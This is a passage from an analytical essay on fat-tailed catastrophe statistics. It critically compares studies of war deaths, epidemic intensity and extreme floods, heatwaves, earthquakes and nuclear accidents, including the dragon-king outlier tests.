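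Clauset's objection that wars need not grow in proportion to the world's population also applies to Cirillo and Taleb's rescaling. Doubling Canada's population, for example, would not make a war in Yemen more violent. He argues that because population has grown so much over two centuries, adjusting for it will almost always produce an apparent decline. Spagat and colleagues respond with an example from homicide. In 2018, India had more than 12 times as many murders as El Salvador, but its murder rate was less than one-sixteenth as high. Someone deciding which country is safer to live in would want to know the rate.

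The number of war deaths is more useful for asking whether states have become less willing or less able to fight huge wars, which is why Braumoeller preferred it. Deaths per person are more useful for estimating the risk to an individual, or the chance that a war kills a given share of humanity, but a fall in this measure may mean only that population grew faster than war deaths. Fagan and colleagues found in simulations that a sudden change in population can hide a change in the sizes of wars or shift its apparent date, so they analysed the two measures separately.

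Battle deaths have other problems as a measure of war. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that military medicine now saves many soldiers who would once have died, so a modern war can have fewer deaths than an equally violent older one. Some wars may even fall below the 1,000-death threshold and be left out of the Correlates of War. Spagat and colleagues accept this, at least in rich countries, but see it as part of the reason war kills fewer people. They also point to a bias in the other direction. Disease killed more American soldiers than enemy action did in every war before the Second World War, and battle deaths exclude almost all of those deaths. The Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China may have killed tens of millions of people, but Project Mars records only about 100,000 soldiers killed in battle. In data that include civilians, such as Cirillo and Taleb's, it would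 be among the largest wars in history.

### Why 1950

Moving the break from 1945 to 1950 changes which period the Korean War belongs to. Spagat and colleagues date each war by its first year and begin the later period in 1951, so Korea, with between 544,000 and 718,000 soldiers killed, counts in the earlier period. Moving it to the later period turns an unchanged rate of wars with more than 100,000 soldiers killed into a slight increase. The Project Mars dataset then has five such wars since the start of 1950, whereas the earlier rate would predict fewer than four.

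There are historical reasons for choosing this date. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1980 that the Korean War shaped the Cold War more than any earlier event had. It led to large defence budgets and American commitments around the world, but both sides also learned from it to fight limited wars. First North Korea and then the American-led forces tried to conquer the other half of the country, and both failed with enormous losses. Spagat and colleagues argue that the great powers learned from this to manage their rivalry, and cite UN peacekeeping and the end of colonial wars as later reasons for the decline.

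This account is plausible, but historians could probably have written a similar one for 1945 or 1965. The analysis by Nygård and colleagues is more persuasive on this point because their date of 1950 came from the data. But testing every year as a possible break raises the chance of finding one in a record that has none, and a fair test has to correct for this.

Clauset also accepts that alliances, trade and democracy seem to make war less likely, and finds it mysterious that the statistics of war look so stable when so much else has changed. He suggests that a decline in wars among European powers may have coincided with an increase in wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. If so, the worldwide totals could have stayed roughly constant even though the causes of war had changed almost everywhere.

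### How a war becomes very large

The tests above treat the size of a war as a single draw from a distribution. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examines how wars reach their final size. A war can become large by starting with intense fighting, lasting a long time, or escalating. Length alone explains little. Since 1946, interstate wars have on average been shorter than civil wars (2.1 years versus 3.5) but have killed 4.5 times as many soldiers.

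They used yearly battle deaths for 299 civil wars and 22 interstate or similar wars between 1946 and 2008. For each year of fighting they calculated an escalation factor, the next year's deaths divided by the current year's:

λ = x(t + 1)/x(t)

A factor of 10 means that the war became ten times as deadly from one year to the next. In 44 percent of cases the factor was exactly 1, mostly because the compilers had only a total for several years and divided it evenly among them. The remaining factors follow power laws in both directions, and a tenfold increase is about as common as a tenfold decrease. The density exponent is 2.1, which implies that about 1 in 45 years of fighting is followed by a year at least ten times as deadly.

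Because these factors multiply, a few bad years in a row can turn a minor war into an enormous one. If a war kills 5,000 people in its first year and then grows tenfold twice, it kills 500,000 in its third. Clauset and colleagues simulated wars this way and reproduced the sizes of civil wars since 1946 and, with more intense fighting, those of interstate wars over the past 200 years. Versions without escalation produced too few large wars.

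They also found that civil wars that kill more than about 500 people in a year tend to become less deadly the next year, which limits their size. Interstate wars showed no such tendency, so they could still escalate when they were already large. This would help explain why the largest wars on record are mostly between states, and it gives some reason to think that Richardson's power law reflects how wars escalate and doesn't just happen to fit the data.

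This evidence is weaker for wars larger than any on record. The interstate data contain only 97 escalation factors, from 18 wars, all far smaller than the Second World War. At some point, a state runs out of soldiers, weapons or the will to continue, and escalation must slow down. The yearly data cannot show where that point is, because no war since 1946 has reached it.

The results still matter for the long peace because, if a war's final size depends mostly on what happens after it begins, preventing wars also prevents some very large ones, even if the distribution of sizes never changes. In the Project Mars dataset, wars began 40 percent less often after 1950. If the prevented wars had been as likely to escalate as the others, the risk of a very large war would also have fallen by 40 percent. The four wars with more than 100,000 soldiers killed are a reason to doubt that the risk fell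 that much, but they are too few to rule it out.

### Wars since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began the kind of war between two large states that many people had thought obsolete in Europe. By March 2023, Spagat and colleagues considered it almost certain that the war was already in the deadliest quarter of conventional wars since 1800. Later estimates of the number of soldiers killed reach several hundred thousand.

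They had already calculated that if four wars between 2012 and 2031 ranked in the deadliest quarter, the significant evidence of a decline in that group would disappear. The war in Ukraine is one, and the wars in Tigray from 2020 and Sudan from 2023 might be others, depending on how many of the dead were soldiers and how much of the fighting was conventional. For wars of all sizes, the evidence of a decline is so strong that they think new wars before 2031 are very unlikely to reverse it.

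In Clauset's model, which assumes that wars begin at an unchanging rate, an interstate war with more than 300,000 battle deaths begins about once every 26 years. The war in Ukraine is consistent with that rate, but it would not be very surprising if the rate had fallen either. The chance of exactly one war that large beginning between 2004 and 2025 is 36 percent if the rate has not changed and 28 percent if it has halved. Someone who previously thought these two hypotheses equally likely should now give the unchanging rate a probability of only 57 percent.

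The same years give slightly stronger evidence of a decline if we count every interstate war with more than 26,625 battle deaths. If Ukraine is the only one since 2003, there were six from 1940 to 2025, or one every 14 years, an even lower rate than in the period Clauset studied. If the rate had stayed constant since 1823, the chance that so few of the 25 large wars would fall after 1939 is about 5 percent, down from about 10 percent. By this count, the lack of other large wars since 2003 strengthens the case for a long peace, although the war in Ukraine, Europe's deadliest in eight decades, weakens it by another count.

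## Epidemics: four centuries of deaths and the chance of a worse one

The recorded rate of epidemics has clearly changed since 1600, though researchers still dispute whether wars begin less often than they used to. Marani and colleagues allow the rate of epidemics to change over time but keep the distribution of their sizes fixed.

### Deaths per person per year

They measure the size of an epidemic by its intensity:

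intensity = deaths / (world population at the start × duration in years)

The influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 killed about 32 million people by the estimate used in the study, although other estimates range from 20 to 100 million. Averaged over three years and a world population of just under 1.9 billion, that is 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year, the highest intensity in the study's record.

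Epidemics can rank differently by intensity than by total deaths. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 18.5 million deaths from the third plague pandemic between 1855 and 1960. The official COVID-19 death count had reached 3.5 million by July 2021, about a fifth as many. But those deaths occurred in only 72 weeks, so COVID-19 had the higher intensity, at 0.33 compared with 0.14 for the plague.

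Marani and colleagues prefer intensity because it determines how well health systems cope. Intensity also has no upper limit, since a disease that killed everyone in a month would have an intensity of 12,000, so they don't use a correction like Cirillo and Taleb's dual distribution. But there is a limit for an epidemic of a given length, and for one that lasts a year it is 1,000.

### A fixed distribution and a changing rate

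The data set lists 476 epidemics since 1600. Marani and colleagues merged outbreaks of the same disease that overlapped in time, wherever they occurred, so that each entry is a separate emergence. They excluded epidemics that were still active, such as AIDS, malaria and COVID-19, and any that vaccines or effective treatments had ended. Because it is often unclear what ended recent epidemics, they dropped all those after 1945.

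This left 395 epidemics, 182 of which have known deaths and durations. For another 108, the sources show only that fewer than 10,000 people died, and for the remaining 105 they give only the dates.

The threshold is 0.001 deaths per thousand people per year, or about 8,000 deaths a year in today's world, and 151 of the 395 epidemics exceed it. The tail exponent of 0.71 comes from a GPD with ξ = 1.40 and σ = 0.0113. The chance that any one epidemic exceeds an intensity i is

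H(i) = 0.38 × (1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001)/0.0113)^(−1/1.40)

where 0.38 is the share of epidemics above the threshold. For the intensity of the 1918 pandemic this gives 1 in 285, or 1.4 such epidemics in a list of 395. The record has one, so the largest epidemics show no clear sign of a bend in the tail. The estimates of ξ and σ also barely change for thresholds between half and twenty times the chosen one.

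The number of epidemics was much less stable. In a conference abstract from 2021, Marani and colleagues give averages between 0.4 and 3.6 per year for different periods, a ninefold difference. To combine this changing rate with the fixed tail, they use the metastatistical extreme value distribution, which Marani had helped to develop for rainfall. If n epidemics begin in a year, the chance that none exceeds i is (1 − H(i))^n. They average this over the years of a 20-year window:

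yearly chance of at least one = 1 − average of (1 − H(i))^n

For rare events, this is almost exactly H(i) times the yearly rate, so tripling the rate triples the risk. The yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as that of 1918 varied between 0.11 and 0.89 percent. The return period was 181 years around 1918 and, based on the epidemics of 2000–2019, is 877 years today. A constant-rate model gives 235 years for every period.

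Some of this variation probably comes from record-keeping. Marani and colleagues accept this for the early part of the record but think recent counts are reliable. I worry more that they combine the number of epidemics since 2000 with sizes from before 1945. The 877-year figure therefore applies to a world with the present rate of emergence but without antibiotics or most vaccines.

### From 38 percent to 17 percent

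The study became known for estimating that a person has a 38 percent chance of experiencing a pandemic similar to COVID-19 in their lifetime, and that this chance might double in the coming decades. The team later found an error in its code, according to the description of *A Global Epidemics Dataset (1500-2020)* (2021), and the journal published a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023). The corrected chance is 17 percent, although the summary box on the paper's first page still gives 38.

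Neither figure is for COVID-19 as it happened. Citing a model of Italy's epidemic, Marani and colleagues assumed that without lockdowns and quarantine eight times as many people would have died, which raises the intensity from 0.33 to 2.63. The chance that an epidemic exceeds this, H(2.63), is 0.0061, or 1 in 164. The corrected return period of 523 years then implies about 0.31 epidemics a year, or six in the two decades to 2019. Over a lifetime, which they take to be 100 years, the chance is

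1 − (1 − 1/523)^100 = 0.17

The original return period of 209 years gives a 38 percent chance. If new diseases emerged three times as often, the corrected chance would rise to 44 percent. The table applies the same formula to two other intensities.

| Epidemic | Intensity | Return period as first published | Corrected return period | Chance in 100 years | Chance if emergence triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
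| COVID-19 as recorded to July 2021 | 0.33 | 59 years | 129 years | 54% | 90% |
| COVID-19 with eight times the deaths | 2.63 | 209 years | 523 years | 17% | 44% |
| Influenza of 1918–1920 | 5.7 | 400 years | 877 years | 11% | 29% |

Multiplying by eight is debatable, because people also isolated the sick and closed ports during the historical epidemics. But official counts miss many deaths. The World Health Organization later estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which gives an intensity of nearly 1.

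The published 95 percent interval for the 1918 pandemic's return period, 730 to 1,081 years, is too narrow. It covers only errors of up to 50 percent in each recorded intensity and leaves out the chance variation in a sample of 151 epidemics. The standard formula for the sampling error of a fitted generalized Pareto distribution gives a range of roughly 320 to 2,400 years.

The evidence for a tripling is also mixed. Marani and colleagues cite a rise in newly emerging diseases between 1940 and 2000, but Gavi's *Predicting epidemics isn't easy. We've created a global dataset to help* presents a newer collection of outbreaks with no clear global increase.

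### An epidemic that kills most of humanity

The same conference abstract gives a return period of less than 12,000 years for a pandemic that kills most of the world's population. This estimate assumes that a vaccine or treatment takes one year to arrive, which Marani and colleagues call optimistic. Publicity for the paper described the pandemic as one that would end human life, but the paper contains no such estimate.

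If an epidemic lasts one year, an intensity of 500 means half of humanity dies, and 1,000 means everyone does. With the corrected rate, the fitted curve gives return periods of about 21,000 years for the first and 35,000 years for the second. The abstract was written before the correction, which would lengthen its figure of 12,000 years to about 26,000.

The fit supports none of these figures. An intensity of 1,000 is 175 times the highest on record. Even if the power law holds that far, sampling error alone gives the return period a 95 percent range of about 5,000 to 260,000 years. The curve also implies that 61 percent of epidemics that kill half of humanity in a year would kill everyone. That percentage depends only on the exponent and doesn't account for people who are immune, live in isolation or recover from the infection.

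### Seventy-two epidemics and a rival curve

Cirillo and Taleb studied total deaths. They listed 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people, applied their dual distribution, and fitted a GPD to the 25 largest, each with about 200,000 deaths or more. Their estimate of ξ, 1.62, is close to Marani and colleagues' 1.40, but its standard error is 0.52, so the true value could easily be below 1, which would make the mean finite.

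They acknowledge this in a footnote. They prefer an infinite mean partly because the largest epidemic, the Black Death, killed 137.5 million people and still accounts for 39 percent of all recorded epidemic deaths. If the mean were finite, the largest epidemic's share would tend towards zero as the list grew.

To test whether errors in the data affected the result, they varied each death toll by up to 20 percent, and ξ stayed above 1 in all 10,000 versions. But 20 percent is far too little, because their own table gives ranges of 17 to 100 million deaths for the 1918 pandemic and 25 to 100 million for the Plague of Justinian.

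Their average toll also seems to contain a mistake. They report a shadow mean of 20.1 million for epidemics above 200,000 deaths, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million. With the scale they estimated for those epidemics, their formula gives about 57 million. It gives 20.1 million only with a smaller scale that makes the curve describe all 72 epidemics. So 20.1 million appears to be the average for the whole list, for which they report 7 million.

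Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the list and found no conclusive evidence for a power law. A lognormal fits all 72 epidemics (p = 0.94), while a power law passes his test only for epidemics with more than about 33,000 deaths. He also simulated lists of 72 epidemics from the lognormal. In these lists, as in the real one, the largest epidemic accounted for a substantial share of the deaths, even though a lognormal has a finite mean.

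Corral also found that the estimated tail exponent rises with the threshold, from 0.34 at 33,000 deaths to 0.45 at about 360,000 and above 1 at the highest thresholds. A lognormal would produce such a rise, and so would Cirillo and Taleb's GPD, because it approaches a pure power law only gradually. Fitting a pure power law to that GPD above 360,000 deaths should give an exponent of almost exactly 0.45. The GPD cannot account for exponents above 1, but those estimates come from very few epidemics. Only three exceed 30 million deaths, and the estimate at that threshold is 1.0 with a standard error of 0.6.

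The next table uses the published parameters to show how much the choice of curve matters. None of the curves has an upper limit, so the last column should be zero.

| Chance that an epidemic with over 1,000 deaths kills more than | 100 million | 1 billion | 7.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corral's lognormal | 1.6% | 0.25% | 0.04% |
| Cirillo and Taleb's GPD | 1.7% | 0.40% | 0.11% |
| Corral's power law | 3.8% | 1.7% | 0.85% |

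The lognormal for epidemics is so wide that it gives an epidemic with a billion deaths more than half the probability that the GPD does. The two power-law tails differ from each other by more than the lognormal differs from the GPD. For the ten explosions, by contrast, replacing a power law with a lognormal made a very large event practically impossible. Corral warns that lognormal risks can be enormous. His curve implies an average final toll of 109 million among epidemics that pass 1 million deaths, a figure he thinks is exaggerated.

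Corral's criticism of the data is harder to answer. The list has only one epidemic, the Black Death, between the Japanese smallpox epidemic of 735 and 1485, but about one every two years since 2000. Of the 17 epidemics with fewer than 10,000 deaths, 15 are in the more recent half. A single history of Spanish epidemics contains ten more with over 10,000 deaths each. As with wars, such gaps can make the recorded tail too heavy, and Cirillo and Taleb again tested for them only by removing events at random. Corral got a similar exponent when he kept only the 50 epidemics from 1485 to 2000, but he suspects that this period is about as incomplete as the rest.

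### What bends the tail and what thickens it

There are reasons to expect a heavy tail for epidemics whatever the quality of the record. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* notes that deaths can follow a power law even when their growth rate has a thin tail. Suppose an outbreak begins with L deaths and grows to L × e^r, where r has an exponential distribution, with P(r > t) = e^(−at). Then

P(deaths > x) = P(r > ln(x/L)) = (x/L)^(−a)

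Modest differences in growth therefore become huge differences in deaths.

Corral describes another way a power law can arise, using a model in which each infected person infects R others on average. If R is below 1, large outbreaks are exponentially rare. If R is above 1, an outbreak either dies out early or grows without limit. At exactly 1, outbreak sizes follow a power law with a = 0.5. People react to a large epidemic by avoiding each other, which pushes R down towards 1, and they may relax again once cases fall. These changes in behaviour can save many lives and still leave epidemic sizes with a heavy tail. If a few people infect very many others, a is higher and the tail is somewhat thinner.

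Both arguments assume an endless supply of people to infect. In the standard epidemic model for a well-mixed population, a disease with R = 2 at the start infects about 80 percent of people before it dies out. If it kills 2 percent of those it infects, it kills 1.6 percent of the population, and it would kill only 2 percent even if it infected everyone. The chance of an epidemic that kills most of humanity therefore depends heavily on how lethal a widespread disease can be, and a list of death tolls does not separate lethality from spread.

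A very lethal disease may also spread less well. Roy Anderson and Robert May argued in 1982 that a pathogen that kills its host quickly has less time to infect others, so natural selection often favours intermediate lethality. The myxoma virus killed more than 99 percent of infected rabbits when Australia released it in 1950, but less lethal strains soon displaced it. This tendency doesn't reliably protect people. Untreated HIV kills almost everyone it infects, but only after years in which they can pass it on. Selection may also act too slowly to help the first populations a new disease reaches.

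Medicine has changed the tail too. Plague caused the Black Death and many of the other epidemics on Cirillo and Taleb's list, but antibiotics now cure most cases if doctors give them early. Travel, however, raises the risk of a very large epidemic. Smallpox killed an estimated 6.5 million people in Mexico in 1520, after ships carried it across the Atlantic, which had previously kept it out. Today nearly everyone belongs to one connected population, so an outbreak can reach more people before anyone notices it.

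### Simulated pandemics

Simulations can include some of these influences directly. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023) simulated tens of thousands of possible respiratory pandemics, starting when a virus passes from animals to people and allowing for travel patterns and armed conflict. They estimated the yearly chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2 to 3 percent. The study appears in the fourth edition of *Disease Control Priorities*, a reference work on health spending, and *Global health 2050* relies on it for its account of pandemic risk.

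Marani and colleagues' corrected return period of 129 years corresponds to an annual probability of 0.8 percent, about a third of the simulated risk. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because the simulations count total deaths from selected types of disease. The simulations also give a finite average of 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics, whereas the fitted GPD has an infinite mean.

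The Center for Global Development, which published the study, puts the yearly chance of a respiratory pandemic with about 10 million deaths at 4.2 percent, or 35 percent per decade. This looks high because only two respiratory pandemics since 1900 have killed that many people, those of 1918 and 2020, and COVID-19 reaches that total only if excess deaths are counted. At 4.2 percent a year, about five would be expected in 125 years, and the chance of two or fewer is about 10 percent. More travel and more contact with animals may have raised the risk over that period, so the older record may understate it.

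The Center nevertheless calls its estimate a lower bound, because the simulations include only some naturally arising diseases. They also leave out engineered pathogens, which could be both highly lethal and easily spread, a combination that natural selection rarely favours. Neither Marani and colleagues' list nor Cirillo and Taleb's includes an epidemic attributed to an engineered pathogen, so the tails fitted to those lists cannot give the chance of an engineered pandemic.

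## Floods, heat, earthquakes and nuclear accidents: tests of extrapolation

Floods and heatwaves, unlike pandemics, break records somewhere every year, and gauges and thermometers measure them far more accurately than historians can count pandemic deaths.

If a fitted tail is right, an event with a return period of T years has about an n/T chance of appearing in an n-year record, when T is much longer than n. A "million-year" flood in a 50-year record is therefore either a 1 in 20,000 coincidence or a sign of a bad fit.

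### Dikes for a 10,000-year flood

On 1 February 1953 a North Sea storm surge killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands. At Hook of Holland, near Rotterdam, the water reached 3.85 metres above the national reference level, more than half a metre above the previous record. The engineer Pieter Wemelsfelder had shown in 1939 that the frequencies of high waters there formed a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale. This exponential tail gave no reason to expect the record to stand.

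After the flood, the government's Delta Committee used a similar line to set the height of new dikes. It estimated that the sea would reach the 1953 level roughly once in 300 years, and chose a design level of 5 metres, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded in any year. On this line, each additional three-quarters of a metre makes a flood ten times rarer. A 300-year flood has a 20 percent chance of occurring in 65 years of measurements, so the 1953 flood fits the line well, though the committee already knew of it when drawing the line.

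The 5-metre estimate is almost impossible to test. The sea has not reached that level in the seven decades since, but there would be a 93 percent chance of this even if the true probability of such a flood were 1 in 1,000 a year. The estimate depends heavily on the shape parameter, ξ. If the scale and the level that the sea exceeds about once a year stay the same, changing ξ from 0 to 0.1 raises the 10,000-year level from 5 metres to nearly 7, and changing it to −0.1 lowers it to about 4. A century of data with one large surge a year gives ξ a standard error of about 0.1, as large as either of these changes.

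Dutch meteorologists later added information from physics by feeding more than 1,500 years of simulated weather from a European seasonal forecasting system into a model of storm surges. The longer record cut the statistical uncertainty to about a quarter of the uncertainty from 118 years of observations, but the estimates still include any error in how the weather model simulates rare storms.

### Rain that should have taken 17 million years

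In December 1999, after an unusually wet fortnight, floods and landslides devastated the coast of Vargas state in Venezuela. *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling* (Coles and Pericchi, 2003) gives an estimate of 30,000 deaths, though other estimates are much lower. The rain gauge at Maiquetía airport recorded 120, 410 and 290 millimetres on three successive days. No earlier daily total in its record was much above 140 millimetres.

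An earlier study had fitted a Gumbel distribution, the generalized extreme value distribution with ξ fixed at zero, to the rainfall on the wettest day of each year before 1999. *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards* (Sisson, Pericchi and Coles, 2005) reports that this fit implied a return period of about 17 million years for the 1999 rainfall. Engineers often used the Gumbel out of habit, and because it is the limiting distribution for the maxima of many well-known distributions.

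Coles and Pericchi made four changes. They estimated ξ from the data, used every day above a threshold instead of one value a year, allowed the tail to differ between two seasons, and averaged over the uncertainty in the parameters. Using only data from before the disaster, they estimated about a one in three chance that a day as wet as the disaster's worst would occur within fifty years, equivalent to a constant yearly chance of 1 in 124.

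They built this model after the flood, when they knew which answer would look right, and Sisson and colleagues concede that the assumption of two seasons is open to criticism. However, a careful analyst could have made all four changes in 1998, and similar changes helped with the record from Lake Managua in Nicaragua. Hurricane Mitch filled the lake to more than twice its previous maximum in 1998. Sisson and colleagues fitted the annual maxima since 1926, leaving out Mitch and eight years with missing data.

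| Event and model | Return period | Chance in a record of that length |
|---|---|---|
| Lake Managua, Gumbel, best estimate | 824,000 years | 1 in 12,700 |
| Lake Managua, Gumbel, Bayesian | 343,000 years | 1 in 5,300 |
| Lake Managua, ξ estimated, best estimate | 916 years | 7% |
| Lake Managua, ξ estimated, Bayesian | 311 years | 19% |
| Vargas, Gumbel | 17 million years | 1 in 350,000 |
| Vargas, Coles and Pericchi's model | equivalent to 124 years | 33% |

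For the lake, most of the improvement comes from estimating ξ instead of fixing it at zero, as the Gumbel distribution does. The estimate was 0.21 with a standard error of 0.11, and a likelihood-ratio test on the earlier data rejects the Gumbel at p = 0.04. An engineer in 1997 could easily have found the Gumbel acceptable, even though the coming flood was 900 times rarer under it than under the best alternative fit.

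These cases are famous because the standard analysis failed, so looking only at them exaggerates the evidence against it. Among 10,000 independent 65-year records, we would expect about 0.8 events with a return period of 824,000 years, so the Managua flood alone does not refute the Gumbel. The Vargas rain is stronger evidence against it, because even among 10,000 independent records as long as Maiquetía's, the chance of any event that rare is only about 3 percent. A fairer test would count failures across many gauges, including those where nothing remarkable happened.

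### The heatwave above the upper limit

Fits to temperature records usually give a negative ξ, which implies an upper limit on temperature. In June 2021 a heatwave in western North America exceeded such a limit. Lytton, a village in British Columbia, reached 49.6°C, breaking the Canadian record by 4.6 degrees. The province's coroners attributed 619 deaths to the heat.

World Weather Attribution, a group of scientists that studies extreme weather soon after it happens, fitted a generalized extreme value distribution to about seventy years of the region's hottest days. The distribution shifted upwards with global temperature to allow for climate change, but the curve fitted to data up to 2020 still gave the 2021 temperatures a probability of zero. When the group included 2021 in the fit, the estimated return period was roughly 1,000 years, though it could have been as short as 100.

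The fitted limit was too low partly because it is sensitive to ξ. If σ is 1.5°C, a ξ of −0.25 puts the limit 6 degrees above the threshold and a ξ of −0.15 puts it 10 degrees above. Seventy annual values are too few to distinguish reliably between the two. The climate scientist Joel Zeder and colleagues tested the method on simulated climates and found that short records tend to make extreme heat look too rare, and that recent warming has worsened this bias. They also found that the result depends on whether analysts include the event that prompted the study, as World Weather Attribution's two fits illustrate.

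A return period of 1,000 years also applies only to the climate of 2021. World Weather Attribution estimated that a comparable heatwave would occur every five to ten years once the world had warmed by 2°C. The chance that an extreme event will exceed the design limit of a dike or power station built to last a century therefore depends more on future warming than on how often such events happened in the past.

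### Borrowing records from other places

Combining a short record with records from similar places effectively lengthens it. Hydrologists often divide each station's annual maxima by that station's average, assume that the rescaled values share one tail, and fit them together. When ξ is near 0.1, fifty annual maxima from one station give an estimate of ξ with a standard error of about 0.16. Thirty independent stations would reduce it to 0.03. The gain is smaller in practice because one storm can affect many stations.

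For the 2021 heatwave, the statistician Likun Zhang and colleagues fitted one model to stations across the American Pacific Northwest, allowing for drought and for the tendency of stations to become hot on the same days. Their central estimates of the upper temperature limits were higher than more than 96 percent of the station temperatures reached in 2021, whereas limits estimated from single stations had been too low across much of the region. This model was again built after the event, but it used information available beforehand.

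Pooling also explains much of why the Gumbel fails for rain. In 2013, the hydrologists Simon Papalexiou and Demetris Koutsoyiannis compared 15,137 rainfall records from around the world. After they corrected for record length, ξ varied little between places and averaged about 0.11, so rain usually has a heavier tail than the Gumbel. The heavier tail is hard to see in short records. The Gumbel fits the largest values in a 136-year rainfall record from Athens badly, but it would have looked adequate with only part of that record.

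Physical models can extrapolate to new conditions in a way that pooling data cannot. Engelke and colleagues cite three studies from 2025 in which weather models trained on past data performed worse than physical models on record-breaking weather. A physical model may contain errors, but its equations for heat and moisture still apply at temperatures never recorded.

### The largest earthquake Japan planned for

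Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step in magnitude (the Gutenberg–Richter law), while the energy they release increases about 32 times. Energy therefore has a power-law tail with an exponent a of about 0.67 and an infinite mean. Sornette and Ouillon (2012) point out in *Dragon-kings* that such a tail cannot continue forever, so hazard maps need a maximum magnitude for each region.

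Government seismologists divided the fault along the trench off northeastern Japan into segments and assigned each an expected earthquake based on those known from the past few centuries. The largest expected magnitude was about 8.2. On 11 March 2011, several segments broke together in the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake, which released about 16 times as much energy as a magnitude 8.2 earthquake would. More than 18,000 people died or went missing, most of them in the tsunami. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant was prepared for waves of about 6 metres, but the water rose to about 14 metres.

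The record was too short to support the assumed maximum. If magnitude 9 earthquakes occur there every 350 years on average, a century of seismometer readings has a 75 percent chance of containing none. But geologists had found other evidence, sand that a tsunami carried kilometres inland in the year 869. In 2008 the geophysicist Robert McCaffrey pooled data from subduction zones, where one plate slides beneath another, and argued that seismologists could not rule out a magnitude 9 earthquake in any of them. Sumatra had produced one in 2004, although an influential theory had implied that its fault was unlikely to do so.

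Plate motion provides a further check, because over long periods earthquakes must release most of the strain that builds up where plates lock together. After the Tohoku earthquake, Yan Kagan and David Jackson used this balance to estimate maximum magnitudes between 9.0 and 9.7 for subduction zones worldwide, and a return period of about 350 years for magnitude 9 in the Tohoku area. Their method depends on how much of the plate motion happens without earthquakes.

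Even where planners now accept that a magnitude 9 earthquake is possible, its estimated probability still depends on the choice of model. In September 2025, Japan's Earthquake Research Committee published two estimates of the probability of a great earthquake within thirty years in the Nankai Trough, south of the main islands. One model gave 60 to 90 percent or more, and the other gave 20 to 50 percent.

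### Dragon-kings

Planners in Japan had set the maximum size too low. The physicist Didier Sornette raises another concern, that the largest events may be more common than the curve fitted to smaller ones implies. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), he called such events dragon-kings. "King" refers to monarchs whose wealth far exceeds what the power law for their subjects would predict, and "dragon" means that these events have a different origin from the smaller ones. Some mechanism, such as a feedback that starts only above a certain size, would turn a few events into runaway disasters.

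Laboratory experiments offer the best evidence that this can happen. Sornette and Ouillon describe rock samples under stress in which the small cracks follow a power law, but the final rupture is far larger than that law predicts. Rats given a low dose of a convulsant drug had seizures whose energies followed a power law, while those given the highest tolerable dose also had a distinct group of very large seizures. Because the experimenters controlled the dose, they could show that the higher dose produced the extra seizures.

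Outside a laboratory, researchers have to infer a second mechanism from the sizes. One test takes the logarithms of the n events above a threshold, after dividing each by the threshold, and sorts them so that x₁ is the largest. It then calculates weighted gaps:

zᵢ = i × (xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁), with zₙ = n × xₙ

For a pure power law, all these gaps are independent draws from one exponential distribution. To test the r largest events, compute

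T = (average of the first r gaps) / (average of the other n − r gaps)

and compare it with the F distribution with 2r and 2(n − r) degrees of freedom. When r is 1, the p-value is (1 + T/(n − 1))^(−(n − 1)).

If an eleventh explosion on the planner's list killed 500 people, ten times the old record, T would be 2.4 and p would be 0.11, so the explosion would not count as a dragon-king even at the 10 percent level. With 5,000 deaths, p would be 0.02. Under a heavy tail, the largest event is often much larger than the second largest without any special cause.

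Several large outliers can also hide one another by making each look less exceptional. Wheatley and Sornette (2015), in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, reduce this problem by leaving all suspected outliers out of the comparison group. A more serious weakness is that the tests often flag ordinary events as outliers when those events come from a curve with a somewhat heavier tail than the tests assume. In Wheatley and Sornette's simulated samples of 30 such events, tests with a nominal false-alarm rate of 10 percent found outliers 30 to 50 percent of the time. A direct comparison of the actual and assumed curves missed the difference about half the time.

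The choice of threshold can also decide whether the largest events count as outliers. Sornette and Ouillon report that Joanna Janczura and Rafał Weron tested insurance claims from catastrophes between 1990 and 2004. The two largest claims were outliers from a power law fitted to all the claims, but no claims, including those from 11 September 2001, were outliers from one fitted only to the largest. The second comparison is more relevant to extrapolation, because a tail fitted above a high threshold need not describe small events.

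At least one published result appears to be wrong. Wheatley and Sornette compare a cholera outbreak that killed 10,276 people in Egypt in 1947 with epidemics since 1960 that each killed between 300 and 10,000, and report p = 0.002. But at least 19 of the later epidemics killed more than 4,300 people, so the 1947 outbreak was less than 2.4 times as deadly as the next largest. With their exponent of about 1.05, the formula above gives a p-value of at least 0.4.

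Sornette and Ouillon count the Vargas rain as a dragon-king, citing Maria Süveges and Anthony Davison, who divided the heavy rainfall at Maiquetía into three types. One type, which included the disaster, consists of long wet spells and has a heavy tail. The other two consist of single-day storms and have upper limits. Analyzing the types together could therefore have hidden the danger, but the mechanism behind other long wet spells is enough to explain the disaster.

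Sornette's candidates among earthquakes are the "characteristic" ones, which break a whole fault segment and would occur more often than the Gutenberg–Richter law implies. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) describes their existence as still debated. Tohoku shows the risk of relying on this idea, because the Japanese seismologists had assumed that segments would keep producing earthquakes of familiar sizes.

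### Nuclear accidents

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 accidents at nuclear facilities since 1946 that killed someone or caused at least $50,000 in damage. They measured costs in 2013 dollars and counted each death as $6 million. Since the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the rate of accidents costing at least $20 million has been roughly stable, at about one a year with 388 reactors in operation. The typical accident became much cheaper after 1980, but the tail of the cost distribution became much heavier, with a tail exponent of about 0.55.

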